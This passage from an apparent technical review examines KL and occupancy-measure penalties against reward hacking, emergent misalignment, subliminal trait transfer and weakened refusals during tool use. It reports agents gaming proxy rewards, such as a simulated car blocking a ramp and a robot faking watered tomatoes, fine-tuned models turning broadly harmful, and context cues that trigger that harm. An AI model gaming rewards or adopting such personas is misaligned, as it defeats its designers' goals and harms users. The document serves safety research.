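A diffuse reference raises the value of a state only if it gives more probability to actions with high rewards. For generated text, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the soft value of an unfinished reply as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over completions sampled from the reference, where r is a completion's reward. If a quarter of those completions have a reward of 3 and the rest have a reward of 0, the soft value is 1.75 at β = 1. If only one in 1,000 has a reward of 3, the soft value is 0.02, however varied the completions are.

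If every action in a state has the same Q, the state is worth that amount under any reference, so extra freedom adds nothing. The agent can also prefer staying where its demonstrators already earn high proxy rewards to going where the reference is uniform. For example, a reference that assigns probability 0.997 to D makes the state worth almost 3.

The agent can also avoid a state because the reference strongly favours a harmful action there. If the reference gives the harmful action B probability 0.997 and the reward for B is −3, the state is worth about −2.6, and the optimal agent avoids entering it. This protection depends on the proxy reward penalising the harm. If B earns 0, the state is worth 0.02, the same as the state where the reference favours the harmless action A.

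The agent must also be able to influence which states it reaches. A chatbot that gives one reply does not choose its prompt, but each word it writes affects the text it has to continue. An agent that uses tools over many turns has far more influence.

Training methods also differ in whether they pass later penalties back to earlier actions. *VAGEN* (2025), which trains agents that handle images and text over several turns, includes a per-token penalty in the reward and uses a learned value function to pass it back to earlier tokens. GRPO, as first published, adds the penalty to the loss instead, so the update to an early token leaves out the later penalties that token leads to.

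An agent that ignores later penalties is still attracted to the uniform state, because it still counts later rewards. In the four-action example, the optimal policy earns an average reward of 2.6 under the uniform reference and 0.06 under the reference that favours A. This gap is larger than the gap in soft value, because the agent incurs most of its penalty in the uniform state.

These results describe an optimal agent that already knows the rewards in the unfamiliar room. A trained agent would have to discover them or predict them correctly. One could test for the attraction by giving two rooms identical rewards, varying only how diffuse the reference is in each, and counting how often trained agents enter each room. Designers could counter the attraction with a penalty that depends on the reference's uncertainty, which a later section discusses.

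### Penalising where the agent goes

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example of how deviations accumulate. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, an agent gave slightly less insulin than its reference policy because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. Its actions stayed close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

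They propose penalising differences in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time an agent spends in each state and takes each action there:

μπ(s,a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)].

Here t counts the steps, and 1(...) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Average reward is the sum of μπ(s,a) · r(s,a), so any change in average reward comes from a change in occupancy.

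Their theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ > 0 over the states and actions that the reference visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference earns. If G is the agent's gain over the reference in true reward and G̃ is its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference, then

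G ≥ (1/ρ) · [G̃ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, the average of μπ/μπ0 − 1 over the agent's own states and actions. If ρ = 0.6 and χ² = 1, the square root in the bound is 0.8. An agent that gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward must then gain at least 0.17 standard deviations of true reward. If it gains only 0.7 of proxy reward, the bound is negative and does not rule out a loss of true reward.

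The proof uses the part of the proxy reward that the true reward does not explain. Under the reference, this part has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far its mean can move when the occupancy measure has a given χ² divergence from the reference's.

The theorem applies only to agents that take only state-action pairs the reference also takes, so it guarantees nothing about new states. χ² is infinite for an agent that enters a new state, so an exact penalty would keep the agent out even if that state were an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every ρ between 0 and 1 there are tasks where some policy beats the reference on both rewards and visits nothing new, but still cannot raise the bound above zero.

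They prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee against a loss. In their counterexample, the reference leaves one state with probability 1 − γ at each step and moves to a second state, from which there is no return. The second state has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. With γ = 0.99, an agent that leaves the first state with probability 2% instead of 1% has a KL divergence of only about 0.004 nats per step there, yet the share of discounted time spent in the second state rises from about half to about two-thirds. If the agent still leaves twice as often as the reference as γ approaches 1, the divergence per step approaches zero, but the shift in occupancy does not.

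This result concerns a penalty averaged over time. The discounted total is more informative, because the KL divergence between two occupancy measures cannot exceed the discounted sum of the KL divergences between actions. A tight limit on that total would therefore also limit the shift in occupancy, but it could be needlessly strict because it would penalise different actions that lead to the same states.

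### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in four realistic environments and a gridworld, with five random seeds for each setting.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cars merging onto a highway | Average speed | Short commute times |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits political costs | Includes political costs |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Emphasises the cost of insulin | Low health risk |
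| Chatbot replies | Score from a 70-million-parameter model | Score from an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Watering tomatoes (gridworld) | Tomatoes that appear watered | Tomatoes actually watered |

Without a penalty, every agent hacked its proxy reward. In the traffic simulator, a car stopped on the entry ramp forever and held up the cars behind it, which let the highway traffic speed along. In the gridworld, the robot stood in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.

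The next table gives the median true reward at the best penalty weight tried for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
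| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The result is clearest in the insulin task, where the action penalty left the agent about as good as its reference, while the occupancy penalty brought it close to an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, even the occupancy penalty achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. In the traffic task, the gain was modest, and a χ² penalty on states alone, at −2.18, did worse than the action penalties.

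These scores show what each method can achieve with a well-chosen weight, which is hard to find without the true reward. In the traffic simulator, cutting the occupancy penalty's weight to a quarter of its best value lowered the median from −1.15 to −54.35, and cutting the action penalty's weight to two-fifths of its best value lowered the median from −1.33 to −45.72.

A χ² penalty discourages behaviour that is rare under the reference much more strongly than a KL penalty does. If an agent visits a state-action pair 100 times as often as its reference does, the log-ratio in the KL divergence is 4.6, while the corresponding χ² term is 99.

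The chatbot experiment compared only the KL and χ² divergences, because penalties on replies and on occupancy are equivalent when the agent gives a single reply to each prompt. The reference scored 16.37, the KL-penalised agents 16.81 and the χ²-penalised agents 16.94. When a separate language model judged the agents against the reference, the χ²-penalised agents won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every run, but one KL-penalised agent hacked its reward and won only 12%.

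### When no penalty weight is suitable

The theorem does not guarantee that a penalty will permit the improvement the designers want. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. They compared a reference policy trained in a version of the world without the hack, a "hacking" policy trained on the observed reward, and an "oracle" policy trained on the true reward. They checked whether any weight λ on an occupancy penalty would score the oracle above the other two.

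Let J be a policy's observed return and D its divergence from the reference. The subscripts O, H and F denote the oracle, the hacking policy and the fixed reference. The oracle beats the reference if λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O. If the hacking policy diverges more than the oracle, the oracle beats the hacking policy if λ > (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O). Suppose the returns are 1 for the reference, 2 for the oracle and 10 for the hacking policy. If the oracle's divergence is 1 and the hacking policy's is 2, no λ works, because it would have to be both below 1 and above 8. If the hacking policy's divergence were 20, any λ between about 0.42 and 1 would work.

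The table gives the share of ten seeds for which a suitable weight existed. The researchers turned each learned value function into a policy in two ways. The "soft" policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and the other takes the highest-valued action but acts at random 5% of the time. The divergence was either KL or the square root of χ².

| Policy and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
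|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the rocks and diamonds environment, the agent normally earns 1 per step for a diamond and loses 1 for a rock, but a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10. No regularisation weight was suitable for any seed, because a weight large enough to suppress this hack would also have made the reference policy rank above the oracle.

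The test ranks three finished policies but does not train any under the penalty. An agent trained with the penalty might find a fourth policy that makes part of the improvement without the hack, so a result of 0% does not mean that training would fail. The agent might also find a different hack, so training could fail even if the result is 100%.

Both papers test the tomato task, with apparently conflicting results. Laidlaw and colleagues' agent improved greatly on its reference, whereas Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable weight for at most 30% of seeds. Differences between the references may explain much of this. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so a better policy was close to the reference. Opryshko and colleagues' reference was trained in a version of the task without the hack, and such policies transferred imperfectly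 to the full version. An occupancy penalty may therefore work best when the reference already visits most of the states that a good policy must visit.

### Estimating occupancy

Designers can read action probabilities directly from the two policies, but they usually cannot calculate how often each policy visits a state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the reference's. For each pair, a perfectly trained discriminator outputs log(μπ/μπ0), the log of the ratio between how often the agent and the reference produce that pair. They use this output to calculate a penalty for each step. In the insulin task, the estimate closely matched the exact ratio.

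The χ² penalty exponentiates the discriminator's output, so a single extreme value can destabilise training. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the penalty at each step and discard the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ². But an accurate discriminator should also give extreme values in states the reference never visits. The penalty there should be unlimited, but with the cap, a large enough reward can outweigh it.

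Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained with the original method still visited some state-action pairs that the reference did not. They attribute this to updating the discriminator too few times between changes to the agent. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but caution that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

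They also prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The bound averages the error over states that the reference visits, so it doesn't limit the error in other states. A finite sample also makes it hard to tell a state that the reference visits once in a million steps from one that it never visits. The discriminator can identify a new state as unusual only after the agent has been there, which is acceptable in a simulator but may be too late outside one.

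Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when a language model's state is the full text so far, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences between token choices. They expect the two to differ once agents hold long conversations or use tools. But the two remain equal if the state is still the full transcript, because the probabilities of the tools' outputs are the same under both policies and cancel from the ratio. An occupancy penalty would differ from a penalty on token choices only if designers grouped different transcripts into shared states, such as "the database no longer exists".

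*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) explains that matching occupancy token by token would require developers to repeatedly sample replies, split them into pairs of preceding text and next token, train a discriminator on the pairs, turn its output into rewards, and update the model. The paper's method compares selected features of whole replies instead. Features could provide the grouping an occupancy penalty needs, but the penalty would then miss any change the features do not record.

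## Does a penalty applied on narrow training data shape behaviour on other inputs?

A KL penalty applied only to a narrow set of training examples can change how a language model behaves on quite different inputs. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on harmful advice in one field and then asked it general questions. Adding the penalty removed more than 90% of the harmful answers even though the penalty did not cover those questions, so the effect must come from how the network generalises.

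### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained a model to answer programming requests with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in its training data.

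One interpretation is that training on insecure code gives the model a broadly misaligned persona. A malicious character would write insecure code, so moving toward that character makes the training examples more probable. The same change in the weights then affects answers about money or boredom. A KL penalty relies on similar generalisation, because it can help on unpenalised inputs only if limiting change on a few examples also limits change elsewhere.

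Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but that much of this effect depended on response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

### A penalty on the harmful examples alone

Kaczér and colleagues used four datasets. One contained code with hidden vulnerabilities, and the others contained subtly dangerous legal, medical and security advice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 harmful examples from one dataset at a time, with the original model as the reference. For each token y of a harmful answer, training maximised

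log π(y|s) − β · KL,

where KL is the divergence between the new model and the reference in state s, and β was 0.1. The first term makes the harmful answer more probable. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the states were the beginnings of the harmful answers in the dataset, so the penalty never covered text that the model itself had generated.

The researchers then asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats each, 24 prompts in all. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also asked each model 30 held-out questions from the training field to see how well it had learned the narrow task.

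Their main alternative was to mix in safety data equal to 5% of the training set's size. The best version excluded refusals and used harmless examples that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | General questions: no defence | General: KL penalty | General: selected safety data | Same field: no defence | Same field: KL penalty | Same field: selected safety data |
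|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.80 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 21.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 18.23 |

Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions, so the penalty removed most but not all of the damage. In the training field, a high percentage of misaligned answers means that the model learned what the dataset taught. The harmful task represents any specialised behaviour a customer might want without side effects. The penalty substantially reduced this narrow learning, by 31% on medical advice and by about 62% on legal advice. The selected safety data left narrow learning intact.

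The penalty led to fewer incoherent answers than the selected safety data did. Between 11% and 23% of answers to general questions were incoherent without a defence, 11% to 15% with the selected safety data, and at most 2.3% with the penalty.

Results on the larger Qwen2.5-32B were similar. The penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 4.18% to zero after training on code, and from 40.83% to 5.83% after training on legal advice. It did better than 5% selected safety data on three of the four datasets, but 50% safety data did better than the penalty on every dataset except code.

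Penalising changes in the network's internal activations instead had almost no effect on misalignment at any of the five weights tried. Either those weights were too small, or restraining activations does not protect against misalignment in the same way as restraining output probabilities.

### Does the penalty only slow learning?

A model that learned nothing from the harmful examples would also show no emergent misalignment. The sweep of penalty weights on the 7B model helps to distinguish this from a more selective effect. In each pair of numbers, the first is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and the second is the percentage in the training field.

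| β | Code | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01 / 51.60 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 25.29 / 22.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 / 52.50 | 15.38 / 53.43 | 23.50 / 22.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 / 50.23 | 10.25 / 52.53 | 18.38 / 19.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 / 25.69 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.96 / 9.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 / 7.46 | 0.00 / 6.60 | 0.04 / 0.63 |

On code, a penalty weight of 0.03 removed 87% of the general misalignment with almost no loss of narrow learning. On medical advice, the same weight halved the general misalignment without reducing performance on the narrow task. On legal advice, it was harder to reduce general misalignment without also reducing narrow learning, and at β = 0.3 the model had learned almost none of the advice.

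The persona account may explain the selectivity. Adopting a malicious character would change the model's predictions at many points in an answer, including in harmless sentences, and every such change would add to the penalty. Learning only the harmful detail would change fewer predictions. The sweep is consistent with this account but doesn't test it.

These percentages come from single training runs. For legal advice at β = 0.1, the paper gives 2.21% in its main results and 2.96% in the sweep, so small differences between methods mean little. The drop from 25% is far larger than that discrepancy.

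Stopping early is a simpler way to limit unwanted learning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning on insecure code and found that, on average, 93% of the task learning came before emergent misalignment appeared. Choosing an earlier checkpoint avoided 71% of the cases of misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Kaczér and colleagues did not include early stopping among their five defences, so it is unclear how much a KL penalty adds to early stopping.

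### Confident references and ignorant ones

Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on harmless tasks that it could not do beforehand. In one, they redefined arithmetic symbols, for example by swapping plus and times so that 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on three such redefinitions from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty at 0.1, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the model trained with the penalty scored 48.2%, and the model trained without it scored 37.0%.

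The other task was to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The untrained model scored 0%. Fine-tuning raised its score to 41.60% without the penalty and 44.55% with it. The reference failed both tasks, but the penalty prevented learning in only one.

The reference's confidence may explain the difference. A model that has seen a great deal of arithmetic is probably almost certain that 4 + 2 equals 6, whereas it may have no strong expectation about a Faroese answer. Suppose the reference gives the correct next token a probability q, and training maximises log p − β · KL(π||π0), where p is the new model's probability for that token. Setting the derivative to zero gives

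log[p/(1 − p)] = log[q/(1 − q)] + 1/(βp).

The penalty hardly hinders learning where the reference is uninformative, but it hinders learning at every decisive token where the reference is confidently wrong. At β = 0.1, if the reference gives the correct token a probability of 1%, the best policy gives it about 99.6%. If the reference gives it one chance in 10,000, the best policy gives it only about 69%. An answer that depends on five such tokens would be entirely right about 98% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second.

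This explanation is an inference, because Kaczér and colleagues did not measure the reference's entropy on either task. It also depends on the direction of the divergence, which their formula does not specify. If they penalised KL(π0||π) instead, the best p would be (1 + βq)/(1 + β), which is at least 91% at β = 0.1 however confident the reference is. Neither direction predicts a complete failure to learn, so training for only one pass through the data may also have contributed.

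The scoring could also explain the Faroese result. The answers are extracts from the passages, and only exact matches count. The untrained model might have found many of the right extracts but worded its answers differently. If so, the reference was neither uninformative nor wrong about the content. Recording the reference's entropy and its probability for each correct token would settle this for both tasks. The penalty's small gain on Faroese also comes from a single run, because the paper's five-seed repeat has no result for the KL penalty.

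### What the general questions leave out

The fine-tuning data didn't include the general questions, but they were familiar to the reference, which almost never gave misaligned answers to them. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty on narrow data can preserve the reference's good behaviour on other inputs, but it doesn't show what happens on questions where the reference is guessing. If the penalty's influence spreads to those questions in the same way, it would preserve the reference's confident errors just as readily.

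The evidence also comes mostly from supervised training. Kaczér and colleagues ran one reinforcement-learning experiment, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty and to 88% at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it fell to 61%, below its starting accuracy. The experiment measured only how much the penalty impeded learning, because the task was harmless and did not induce misalignment.

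Standard questions can also miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. They then added a system prompt that asked for every answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training context. With only 20% insecure code, the share of misaligned answers was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

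The cue can be a topic instead of a format. Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

Training on harmless chat after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers more than training on the two together. But after 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times as often as without that prompt.

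Dubiński and colleagues studied data mixing, later harmless training and special training prompts, but not a KL penalty. Their results give particular reason for caution about the selected safety data that Kaczér and colleagues used, because adding it is also a form of mixing. A KL penalty on the harmful examples applies directly in contexts like the training data, so it might leave less misalignment for cues resembling that data to trigger. However, the penalised models still gave harmful answers to many questions in their training field, so one cannot assume that they would pass tests with such cues. The next section considers whether behaviour learned in chat persists when a model acts as an agent.

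### Penalties on separate safety prompts

Developers can also apply the penalty to different inputs from those that teach the task. The model trains on the customer's data without a penalty, while a KL term keeps its predictions close to the reference on a separate set of safety prompts. The task loss and the KL term then don't conflict directly on the same tokens, but the penalty protects behaviour on other inputs only if its effect generalises from the safety prompts.

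Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods of this kind in *Selective Generalization* (2025). In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies to try to protect its other behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data prevented broad misalignment only when the researchers weighted them so heavily that task performance suffered. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off than mixing, and also beat more elaborate methods.

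Mixing the examples into the training data trains the model to reproduce replies that another source wrote, so it can learn their style without keeping its own good behaviour in general. Applying the KL penalty on the same examples trains the model to match the reference's full distribution over next tokens, which contains information about many replies besides the one in the dataset.

In a second experiment, the protection did not generalise far. The researchers trained the small model Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In part of the data, users proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model learned to agree, and began to confirm wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine even when it could answer correctly itself. To prevent this, the researchers had examples of an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Only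 corrections about greatest common divisors protected the model on that subject. Results varied considerably between runs.

Azarbal and colleagues conclude that narrow safety data may protect mainly the subjects semantically related to it. This is a serious limit for a designer worried about unfamiliar states, because it is hard to choose safety prompts that resemble a situation nobody has foreseen.

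Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, combined a KL penalty on 100 safety examples with a change to the training updates. At each step, their method compares the gradient for the customer's task, g_user, with the gradient for safety, g_align. If the two point in conflicting directions, so that g_user · g_align is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

g′_user = g_user − [(g_user · g_align)/‖g_align‖²] · g_align.

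SafeGrad's update makes progress on the task without directly undoing the safety term. Yi and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT with a sentiment-classification dataset that contained 5% to 25% harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, 35% to 54% of the model's responses to harmful requests were unsafe. With SafeGrad, 3.3% to 4.4% were unsafe, and task accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on average.

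The gain over ordinary fine-tuning comes from the KL term and the corrected gradients together, so we cannot tell how much the penalty contributes alone. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the safety examples, so the experiment shows protection only on new harmful requests of a familiar kind. This is a much smaller generalisation than from medical advice to general conduct.

A penalty toward the starting model has no effect at the first training step, because the two models are still identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. *Two to Tango* (2026), which uses safety prompts to choose training examples, therefore switches on its KL-based scoring only after a short warm-up or the first real update. The penalties of Kaczér and colleagues and of Yi and colleagues also take effect only after the model has moved away from its starting point.

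Other proposals concentrate the penalty where it should matter most. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies it only to safety-related tokens, so training could still change the meaning of arithmetic symbols. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) adjusts the penalty's weight according to a safety signal, which a later section discusses.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The training examples that cause emergent misalignment are visibly harmful, but in subliminal learning a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though they seem unrelated to it. For instance, when a teacher that prefers owls generates lists of numbers, a student trained on them becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect occurs reliably only when the teacher and student share the same base model.

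In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty as a way to reduce subliminal learning in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and collected its number sequences or its worked solutions to school mathematics problems. After removing any example that mentioned the animal, they trained a student, which was a copy of the same model, on the rest. They then measured the probability that the student would name the animal in response to 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", which were also inputs where the penalty had not been applied.

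Liminal training penalises KL(π0||π) on the teacher's completions. The penalty weight is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then declines steadily to zero. With number sequences, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points on average, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. With mathematics solutions, the increases were 3.32 and 0.85 points. Students given liminal training still learned mathematics almost as well, gaining 22.2 points of accuracy compared with 23.0 under ordinary fine-tuning, although Llama-3-8B's gain was about 7 points smaller.

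These probabilities are averages over the whole training run. They include the first pass, when the penalty was at full strength, so they could understate a trait that grew as the penalty faded.

A strong penalty applied only in the first pass gave one of the best trade-offs between learning the task and avoiding the trait. A penalty applied only in the last pass did worse than a constant penalty. Early stopping, which had looked promising against emergent misalignment, did not prevent the students from acquiring the trait.

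The contrast was clearest in an experiment where the teacher solved the problems in French. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over training. The table shows how the schedule changed this figure and the student's maths accuracy.

| Training | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
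| Penalty in first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Penalty in last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

This result shows that an early penalty can separate a skill from the style in which the teacher demonstrates it. It was not subliminal learning in the strict sense, because the French was visible in the training data and the teacher was a different kind of model from the student. Why the early steps matter so much is unknown. The student may learn the trait before the task, or the first updates may set a direction that later ones follow.

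Besides harmless traits such as animal preferences and French, Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to pass on misalignment, but could not do so reliably. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that harmful behaviour did transfer to a Qwen model, which gave malicious responses 29.55% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. A KL penalty reduced the rate to 20.06% at a weight of 1 and to 3.57% at a weight of 5. It also lowered task accuracy, by 3.5 percentage points at the lower weight and 12.3 at the higher.

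The paper's own method, corridor regularisation, measures the model's drift along an internal direction associated with the trait and penalises it only outside a permitted band. It reduced the rate to 6.45% with no loss of accuracy. The rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.25 points, so the method's advantage over a strong KL penalty lies in accuracy more than in safety. But researchers must know which trait to measure before they can use such a method. A KL penalty discourages every change in the model's predictions on the training data, which lowers accuracy but can also suppress a trait that nobody has identified.

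Some forms of regularisation may have the opposite effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that less of the trait transfers as the rank of the fine-tuning adapter rises. The adapter is a small set of added weights, and its rank limits the number of directions in which training can change the model. A low rank restricts changes to the model's weights but does not penalise changes to its predictions. Training may then have to make a few broad changes instead of many specific ones, and a broad change could easily transfer a trait too. This explanation would be compatible with the benefit of a KL penalty, which acts on the predictions themselves.

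## Do regularised dispositions persist in new kinds of situation?

Some learned behaviour carries over to new situations, but few experiments show how much of this a KL penalty causes. Language models that refuse harmful requests in chat often carry out similar requests when they can use tools. Driving agents regularised toward human driving keep most of their advantage in new scenes. The reward, the training data and how the network generalises also affect these results, and most researchers test either finished models or only one or two penalty settings.

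### From chat to tools

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open-weight language models a tool that fetches web pages. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a relevant page. A harmless version of each request asked the model only to summarise that page. The models called the tool for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests, but the rate for the harmful ones ranged from 8% to 90% across models. When the models called the tool for a harmful request, they then gave a harmful response 74.5% of the time on average.

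A written refusal did not reliably prevent a tool call. In about a third of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests but often answered from memory instead, so 67.2% of its responses were harmful. A test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it as the safest of the seven models.

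Refusal training in plain text partly transferred to tool calls. In three combinations of model and training recipe, it reduced harmful calls while the model still used the tool for harmless requests, though some harmful calls remained. The study used only one random seed, so the effect might differ in a repeat. The training also covered the same harmful behaviours as the test, so only the form of the response was new.

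*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) examines why refusals weaken by changing the situation in steps, first adding a system prompt that describes an agent, then a tool, and then an instruction to call it. All eight models refused nearly everything in conversation, but refused less after all three additions. The agent prompt alone made little difference. With the standard version of that prompt, adding the tool accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop in refusals, depending on the model.

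*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) finds that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to its safety with tools. In the worst case, the gap between the two was 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat. An internal signal linked to refusal was weaker during tool use in four of the five models. Restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four models, so the weaker signal cannot fully explain the gap.

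Long episodes may weaken refusals further. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that multimodal models refuse harmful requests less often when they use tools, partly because the request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Showing the model the original request and image again before its final answer restored some refusals. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) finds that the role description, tool instructions and tool specifications in an agent's prompt also weaken the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

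These experiments test finished models and do not vary a KL penalty, but they suggest what a penalty toward such a model would preserve. The same reference policy can behave well in chat and still assign high probability to harmful tool calls. If it calls a tool with 99.9% probability on a harmful request, an agent that never calls the tool there has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference. A penalty applied only to chat prompts could affect the tool calls only through the network's generalisation.

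### News articles and multi-step instructions

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared RLHF models with the supervised models that served as their references. All the models started from LLaMA 7B, and the main experiments used a penalty weight of 0.05. The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. The instruction-following models were tested on instructions from other datasets and on a harder set of multi-step instructions. GPT-4 judged whether each output was better than a standard answer.

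The RLHF models outperformed their references on every test set. Both kinds of model lost about the same amount of quality on news articles, but the RLHF model lost much less than its reference on the multi-step instructions. An infinitely large penalty would produce the reference itself, so relaxing the penalty improved performance on unfamiliar inputs in these tests.

RLHF's apparent advantage on news articles may reflect how GPT-4 judges summaries, because human labellers did not show the same preference. When Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of human labellers, GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries above the standard ones 24% of the time and the reference policy's summaries above them 8% of the time. The labellers favoured each model's summaries over the standard ones 30% of the time.

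Best-of-16 sampling helps identify the cause of the loss of quality. The reference writes 16 answers, and the reward model picks the best. No answer can become more than 16 times as probable as before, so the KL divergence from the sampling distribution is at most log 16, or 2.8 nats. This method beat RLHF at summarising both Reddit posts and news. It doesn't train the policy further, so its drop in quality on news must come from the reference or the reward model. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, so Kirk and colleagues attribute the drop to the reference.

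Kirk and colleagues also tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1 on the summarisation task. Larger weights generally lowered quality on both Reddit posts and news, as expected if they kept the agent closer to a weaker reference. But they also reduced the variety of summaries for the same post, even though the reference's summaries were more varied than the RLHF model's. Under the closed form, larger weights should have increased variety, so these runs probably did not reach the optimum. Kirk and colleagues did not measure how uncertain the reference was about news articles, so these results don't establish whether the penalty acted differently where the reference was uncertain.

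### Driving in unseen scenes

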